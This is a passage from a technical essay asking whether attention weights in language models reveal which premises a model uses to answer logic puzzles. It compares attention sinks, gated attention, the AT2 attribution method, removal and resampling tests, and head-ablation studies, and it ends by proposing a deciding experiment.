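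Weighting attention by value norms removes the sink, but it doesn't determine how much the idle heads' remaining attention to the premises contributes. In the ten-head example, suppose every premise's value vectors have length 1. If the ten heads copy vectors at right angles to one another, the summed vectors have lengths of 0.15 for P1, 0.12 for P2 and 0.20 for P3, so the distractor, P2, comes last. If the vectors all point the same way, the lengths are 0.24, 0.39 and 0.29, and P2 comes first. In that case the layer does copy most from P2, and it was a mistake to call the nine heads idle.

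### Training models without sinks

Gated attention gives a head another way to add nothing. In its simplest form, the model computes a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 from the vector at position $i$ and multiplies the head's output by it:

$$y_i = g_i \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

With a gate, a head can reduce its output by setting $g_i$ close to zero, so it doesn't need to attend to a position with a short value vector. Su and colleagues report that gating reduces sinks and improves performance. But raw attention weights can still mislead. If the gate is 0.01, the head copies very little from P3 even with a weight of 0.9 on it, so any measure of what the head copied has to include the gate.

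A proposal by Miller, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* describes, is better suited to reading attention maps. It adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax. With a constant of 1, the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

If three positions all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, while this version gives each about 0.007. An idle head therefore shows weights near zero on the attention map. A model has to be trained with either design, so neither helps with an existing model that has sinks.

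Removing one kind of sink may also encourage another. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers with and without gates. Gating reduced idle sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased what they call broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Broadcast sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and add much the same vector to many positions.

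### Sinks that carry information

Broadcast sinks and idle sinks produce the same bright column in an attention map, so Fesser and colleagues intervened on both kinds in trained vision transformers. Setting a sink's value vector to zero changed the final vectors substantially when it was a broadcast sink, but very little when it was idle. Discarding all sinks as noise would therefore discard part of what the model computes.

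Yet a broadcast sink's contribution may not depend on the particular input. Fesser and colleagues found that replacing its value vector with that of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's. In the heads they tested, the sinks added something close to a constant. Such a constant could affect the model's performance without being evidence that the model used any premise.

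The evidence from models that process language is more mixed. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing some sink-heavy heads improved performance and removing others reduced it, even when the heads gave similar weight to their sinks. The paper takes this as a sign that the sinks' value vectors carry information. But removing a head also removes whatever it copies from other positions, and that loss could explain the reduced performance instead.

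Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemma-4 isolate the sinks better. In its sliding-window layers, where the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it, a few image tokens take 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary length, which dominate the output of those layers. Altering the tokens' keys changed the output distribution far more than it did in the other models, although Gemma-4-12B's accuracy fell only from 68% to 65%.

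Whether an attention sink can carry information about a premise depends on the sink's position. Under a causal mask, a start token at the beginning of the prompt attends only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every prompt with that start token. It therefore can't carry any premise's content to the answer, and discarding its weight can't cause an analyst to miss a premise that the model read. The amount of weight on it can still matter, because it determines how much is left for other positions.

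This argument doesn't apply to a sink that is the first word of P1, or to one that comes after some of the premises. A period, for example, may be a sink and also store information from the sentence before it. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering out everything except content words before analyzing attention, because the sinks in its translation model are language tags and punctuation. In a model that stores premises at periods, as the fine-tuned GPT-2 apparently did, this filter would remove the positions from which later layers get the premises.

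Fesser and colleagues' swap can distinguish these cases in a logic puzzle. It runs the Rex prompt twice, once with "All dogs bark" as P3 and once with "No dogs bark". It then keeps the attention weights from the first run and replaces only the value vectors at the period after P3 with those from the second. If "yes" becomes less likely, some head was reading P3's content there. If nothing changes, even a large weight on that period is no evidence that the model used P3.

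## Do attention scores agree with what happens when a premise is removed?

A removal test is the most direct check on an attention score, because it measures premise use itself. The results described so far provide little evidence of whether the two agree. Research from 2019 found that attention in BiLSTM classifiers agreed only weakly with leave-one-out results. In the pruning test on GPT-2, accuracy depended on the heads MechanisticProbe reads, but the test removed heads, not premises. More recent studies have intervened on language models that generate text, and found that agreement depends heavily on which heads the researchers read.

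### Learning which heads to trust

The best result for attention is in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025). They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of a football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Attention averaged over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

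Their method, AT2, therefore learns how far to rely on each head. Let $Y$ be the text the model generates and $s$ a part of the prompt, such as a premise. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, AT2 adds up the weights on the tokens of $s$ and averages the total over the tokens of $Y$:

$$\bar a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} a^{\ell h}_{ij}$$

The score of $s$ is then a weighted sum over all the heads:

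$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, which is the same for every prompt. AT2's training starts with all the coefficients equal, which is equivalent to plain averaging.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the coefficients on removal tests. For each of 2,000 examples, they blocked attention to about half of the tokens, chosen at random, in every layer and head. They did this 32 times per example and recorded how likely the model was to generate the same sentence each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that sentence. The tests take about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new prompt afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

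They judged the scores by two metrics. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of $Y$ after removing the $k$ parts with the highest scores:

$$\log p(Y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(Y \mid \text{prompt without the top } k)$$

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It takes many random subsets $v$ of the prompt's parts, keeps only the parts in $v$, and compares the probability of $Y$ with the sum of the scores of those parts. With $\rho$ for Spearman's rank correlation,

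$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(p(Y \mid v),\ \sum_{s \in v}\tau(s)\Big)$$

AT2 outperformed plain averaging and gradients on both metrics when Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarized news articles and answered questions from documents. The toughest comparison was with full ablation, which fits separate scores to each example using 32 to 256 removal runs on that example. AT2 performed about as well as full ablation with a substantial number of runs, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. The pattern was the same for tracing DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's answers back to its written reasoning. Coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself.

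A model's attention weights can contain good information about which parts of a prompt it depends on, and averaging over heads can lose much of that information. This makes it more likely that averaging caused MechanisticProbe's low selection scores. But the reason to trust AT2 is the removal tests, because nothing in the weights themselves indicates which heads to rely on. The coefficients don't suggest a rule that would carry over to other models either, since the large ones were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread over all the layers of the other two models.

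HotpotQA is the closest of the evaluation datasets to a set of logic puzzles with known proofs. Each question requires two passages, and the others are distractors. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the models' answers more than keeping those selected by plain averaging or by 32 removal runs. This is good evidence that AT2 finds relevant passages, but weaker evidence that it finds the passages a model used. If a model had relied on the wrong passage, a faithful measure would score that passage highly, and the answer would stay wrong.

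### What the two metrics reward

The top-$k$ drop comes from work on tracing answers to the documents in a prompt, and the LDS from work on tracing a model's behavior to its training examples. Both can mislead when a proof needs two premises at once. The Rex problem with its invented scores shows how. Suppose that the model is likely to answer "yes" if both P1 and P3 are present, and equally unlikely to do so in every other case. There are eight subsets of the three premises, so we can compute the LDS over all of them:

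| Measure | Two highest scores | Does removing them break the proof? | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | P2, P3 | yes | 0.50 |
| Value-norm weighting | P3, P2 | yes | 0.63 |
| Rollout | P2, P1 | yes | 0.50 |
| Flow | P1, P2 | yes | 0.63 |
| Value norms and rollout combined | P3, P1 | yes | 0.76 |
| Equal scores for P1 and P3, zero for P2 | P1, P3 | yes | 0.82 |

The top-2 drop is the same in every row because losing either P1 or P3 is enough to break the proof. A large drop therefore shows that the answer depends on at least one of the premises a measure ranks highest, but the others could be distractors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the drop for $k = 5$, which would remove every premise from a puzzle this short.

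The LDS does separate the measures, but even the ideal scores in the last row reach only 0.82, because a sum of scores rises when either premise is added, while the model's answer changes only when both are present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation of AT2, since attention weights don't capture interactions between parts of the prompt. Keeping the two highest-scoring premises and removing the rest, as Huang and Chan did with tokens, would be a better test of a proof tree, and only the scores in the last two rows would pass it.

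### Sentences in a written chain of reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each sentence it writes can serve as a premise for later ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such sentences matter in solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

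Their main intervention is resampling. They cut the solution off just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the results with 100 continuations that kept the sentence. To make sure the sentence was gone, they counted only continuations that replaced it with something different in meaning. The effect on a later sentence is the change in the probability that the model writes something equivalent to it.

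The attention score was the average attention that each sentence received from sentences well after it, measured in receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Its rank correlation with the sentence's average effect on later sentences was 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.30. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so attention carries some information about a sentence's effect. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks, far too little to identify the sentences on which a later step depends.

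This test is less favorable than AT2's. Bogdan and colleagues chose the heads for how narrowly they focus, not for how well they predict the results of an intervention. The score also depends on a sentence's position. Late sentences share attention with more other sentences, but they are closer on average to the sentences that follow them. The measured effects are also on later sentences, not on the final answer.

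Interventions are also an uncertain standard for judging attention scores. In a second intervention, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The receiver-head score correlated at 0.19 with this effect. Across pairs of sentences, the effects measured by the two interventions correlated at only 0.20, or 0.34 when the sentences were fewer than five apart. These last two figures concern pairs of sentences, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 0.22, but they suggest that the attention scores aren't the only reason for the weak agreement.

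The interventions give different results because written reasoning repeats information. Suppose sentence 10 works out a number, sentence 20 repeats it, and sentence 30 uses it. Blocking attention to sentence 10 leaves the copy in sentence 20 intact, so sentence 30 may hardly change. Resampling from sentence 10 makes the model regenerate sentence 20 too. Blocking therefore measures a sentence's direct effect, while resampling measures its total effect. The same applies to premises in the prompt. If the model has already written "all dogs bark" in its reasoning, blocking attention to P3 at the answer gives little evidence about whether the answer depends on P3.

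Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, give a clear example of what this does to attention maps. They showed language models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often, so every occurrence of a target letter counts equally toward the correct answer. They estimated each position's influence by regressing the model's final preference on the letters. Because they generated the sequences themselves, the regression estimates how much changing a letter would affect that preference on average, though it doesn't test removal on a single prompt.

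Xue and colleagues measured attention in four small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. When the models answered directly, the last letters in the sequence had the most influence, and attention from the answer also peaked at the last letter. When the models reasoned first, every position had nearly equal influence, but attention from the answer to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last. In most of the trials they inspected, the model had gone through the letters one at a time while reasoning and written down counts, which the answer attended to. Someone who analyzed attention only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored most of the sequence.

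### Heads that choose premises and rules

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, come closest to studying proof trees. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 to write out deductions in a fixed symbolic format that lists each step's premises, then its rule, then its conclusion. The models were least certain when selecting a premise, deciding whether to add another, or selecting a rule.

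To find the heads behind these choices, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differ in a relevant fact or rule, so that the correct next token differs too. They ran the model on the altered prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original choice returned:

$$p(\text{original token} \mid \text{altered prompt, head restored}) - p(\text{original token} \mid \text{altered prompt})$$

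Heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made the choices. A few heads had very large effects. Restoring one head in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the original rule by more than 0.30 on average, and the largest effects in the Qwen models were above 0.12.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the top heads for all three choices, about 3% of each model's heads, by setting their outputs to zero. On their own symbolic puzzles, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Removing the heads for just one of the choices, about 1% of the total, hurt performance more than removing 3% at random.

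The benchmark results followed the same pattern. With heads knocked out, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three, both slightly below chance. Nguyen and colleagues report that the models kept to the format but wrote incorrect deductions and then mostly guessed.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for any one choice hurt performance about as much as removing random heads, but removing all of them together hurt it substantially more. The heads are evidently used for more than logic, and the paper's introduction understates the loss on general knowledge when it calls it slight.

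Nguyen and colleagues drew their random heads from the whole model, which weakens the comparison because some of the difference could reflect which layers the heads were in rather than what the heads do. Bogdan and colleagues controlled for this by removing the same number of heads from each layer. When they removed 512 of their model's 1,920 heads, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% for receiver heads and to 37.3% for other heads. This difference is still significant, but much smaller.

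A model's choice of premises can depend on very few heads, which would explain why AT2 does better than plain averaging. But Nguyen and colleagues intervened on the heads' outputs and did not compare the attention weights with the effects of those interventions. A head can be necessary for choosing premises even if it attends most to a premise other than the one it helps to choose.

### Two proofs for one answer

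Removal tests have limits of their own. Add two more premises to the Rex prompt:

- P4: Rex is a terrier.
- P5: All terriers bark.

The answer now follows from P1 and P3, and independently from P4 and P5. Deleting any one of these premises leaves a complete proof, so a model that reasons perfectly would still answer "yes". Judged by leave-one-out, none of the five premises in the prompt matters. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in written reasoning, where a sentence may have several causes, each sufficient on its own.

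The definition of premise use therefore has to cover sets of premises. Removing P1 and P4 together changes the answer even though removing either alone does not. Random removal, as in AT2's training, detects this. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever at least one complete proof remains, and each premise has an even chance of staying. With P1 in the prompt, a complete proof remains if P3 is there or if both P4 and P5 are, which has probability 5/8. Without P1, both P4 and P5 have to be there, which has probability 1/4. P1's score is the difference, 3/8. P3, P4 and P5 get the same score, and the distractor P2 gets zero.

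But these scores don't show which premises belong to the same proof. The four scores would be the same if P1 belonged with P5 and P3 with P4. To find the pairs, a researcher has to look at individual subsets and see that the model still answers "yes" with only P1 and P3 but not with only P1 and P5.

Even testing all 32 subsets can't show whether a model works through both proofs at once or follows the proof from P1 and P3 first, turning to P4 and P5 only when that proof fails. Both kinds of model would give the same answer to every version of the prompt, so no test based only on answers could tell them apart.

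Intervening inside the model could provide evidence here that deletion can't. One could run the full prompt, replace only the vectors that heads copy from P4 and P5, and hold everything the first proof contributes at its original value. If the log-odds of "yes" didn't change, the second proof contributed nothing in that run. The evidence would come from this replacement, though attention weights could suggest which heads to try.

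### When removal disturbs the model

Deleting text can change a model's answer just because the model has never seen an input like the one that remains. AT2's training removes random tokens, which can turn "All dogs bark" into "All bark". If the answer then changes, the cause may be the loss of a premise the model needed, or it may be the garbled text. Bogdan and colleagues say that blocking attention raises the same problem. This is partly why they compared it with resampling, which uses only text that the model itself would generate.

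For a logic puzzle, replacing a premise is usually safer than deleting it. Replacing P1 with "Rex is a blick" keeps the form of P1 and the position of every other sentence. A made-up word is also less risky than a familiar one. "Rex is a cat", for example, would combine with P2 to imply that Rex purrs, so the test would measure the effects of both losing P1 and adding a new inference.

The opposite error occurs when a removal has too little effect because other parts of the model compensate. This may have happened when Bogdan and colleagues knocked out attention heads. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference to accuracy, and removing 256 receiver heads reduced it only to 48.8%. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long written reasoning gives a model many opportunities to correct errors and compensate.

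Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found a similar result in a small classifier that detects malicious prompts. Removing the six heads with the highest influence scores lowered its F1 by no more than 0.015. They suspect redundancy but did not test for it, and the heads could also have been less important than their scores suggested. One way to tell would be to repeat the removal with the remaining heads held at their original outputs. A much larger drop in F1 would mean that those heads had been compensating.

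### An annotated proof is a different yardstick

Some researchers compare a model's internals with a proof annotated by people or another model instead of running removal tests, as Hou and colleagues did with their labels. Annotations and removal tests can disagree. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split models' written reasoning into steps and annotated the links between them, such as an inference from an earlier step or a check on it. They then tested whether blocking attention to one step, using the method of Bogdan and colleagues, predicted which later steps had an annotated link to it.

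For QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, the predictions were better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the one, two or three steps just before it. This comparison didn't use attention weights, so it isn't direct evidence against them, but it shows how much the results of an intervention can differ from an annotation of the same text.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the intervention's measured effect is averaged over every token in the later step, including words unrelated to the inference. Blocking the previous sentence could change how the next one begins without changing its conclusion. Annotation errors may explain another part. Human annotators agreed closely on 31 solutions, but a language model annotated most of the others, and its links reached an F1 of only 0.646 against the human ones.

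Even a perfect annotation would show only what is enough for the conclusion, not how the model reached it. For example, Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' solutions have no chain of links to the final answer, and they call these steps unused. But an abandoned error could still have affected the answer by steering the model away from a method that would have failed. Ruling that out would require removing the step and checking whether the answer changes.

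### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies compares raw attention, value-norm weighting, rollout and flow with removal tests on logic problems whose proofs are known, and perhaps no study does. Abnar and Zuidema compared three of the four with blanking, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared versions of the same three with masking, but both used classification tasks.

A suitable experiment would use short, six-premise puzzles about invented categories. Some puzzles would have one proof and others two. The order of the premises would vary, and the irrelevant premises would share as many words with the question as the needed ones do. The model would answer "yes" or "no" immediately, so that it couldn't write down intermediate results.

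Six premises have 64 subsets, so testing all of them on 1,000 puzzles would take 64,000 runs, the same number as AT2's training. For each subset, the researchers would replace the missing premises with harmless sentences of the same form and record the log-odds of "yes". The smallest subsets that preserve the answer would be sufficient for this model, whether or not they form valid proofs.

Researchers would then compute the four measures, the combination of value norms and rollout, and AT2 on the full prompts. They would have to choose the layers, the heads and the way of combining tokens on a separate set of puzzles, because trying many versions and reporting the best would favor attention. Simple baselines should include word overlap with the question, a premise's position in the prompt, and the scores that evenly spread attention would produce.

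When the model solves a puzzle by the correct proof, the premises it uses are the same as the relevant ones, so a measure that detected only relevance would do as well as one that detected use. Distinguishing the two requires cases in which removal tests identify different premises from those in the proof.

Researchers could create such cases by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on puzzles in which a shortcut always works, such as answering "yes" whenever a rule ends with the property in the question. If removal tests confirmed that this copy had learned the shortcut, researchers could then give both copies the same Rex-like puzzle. The correct proof needs P1 and P3, but the second copy's answer would depend only on P3. A measure of premise use should therefore pick out only P3 for the second copy. If it still picked out both, it would be detecting the premises the puzzle requires even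 when the model didn't use them.

The researchers should learn AT2's coefficients on the first copy and apply them unchanged to the second. If the coefficients still predicted the removal results, attention could reveal a strategy that no one had tested for. If they didn't, researchers would have to run new removal tests every time the model's strategy changed, and reading the attention weights would save little work.
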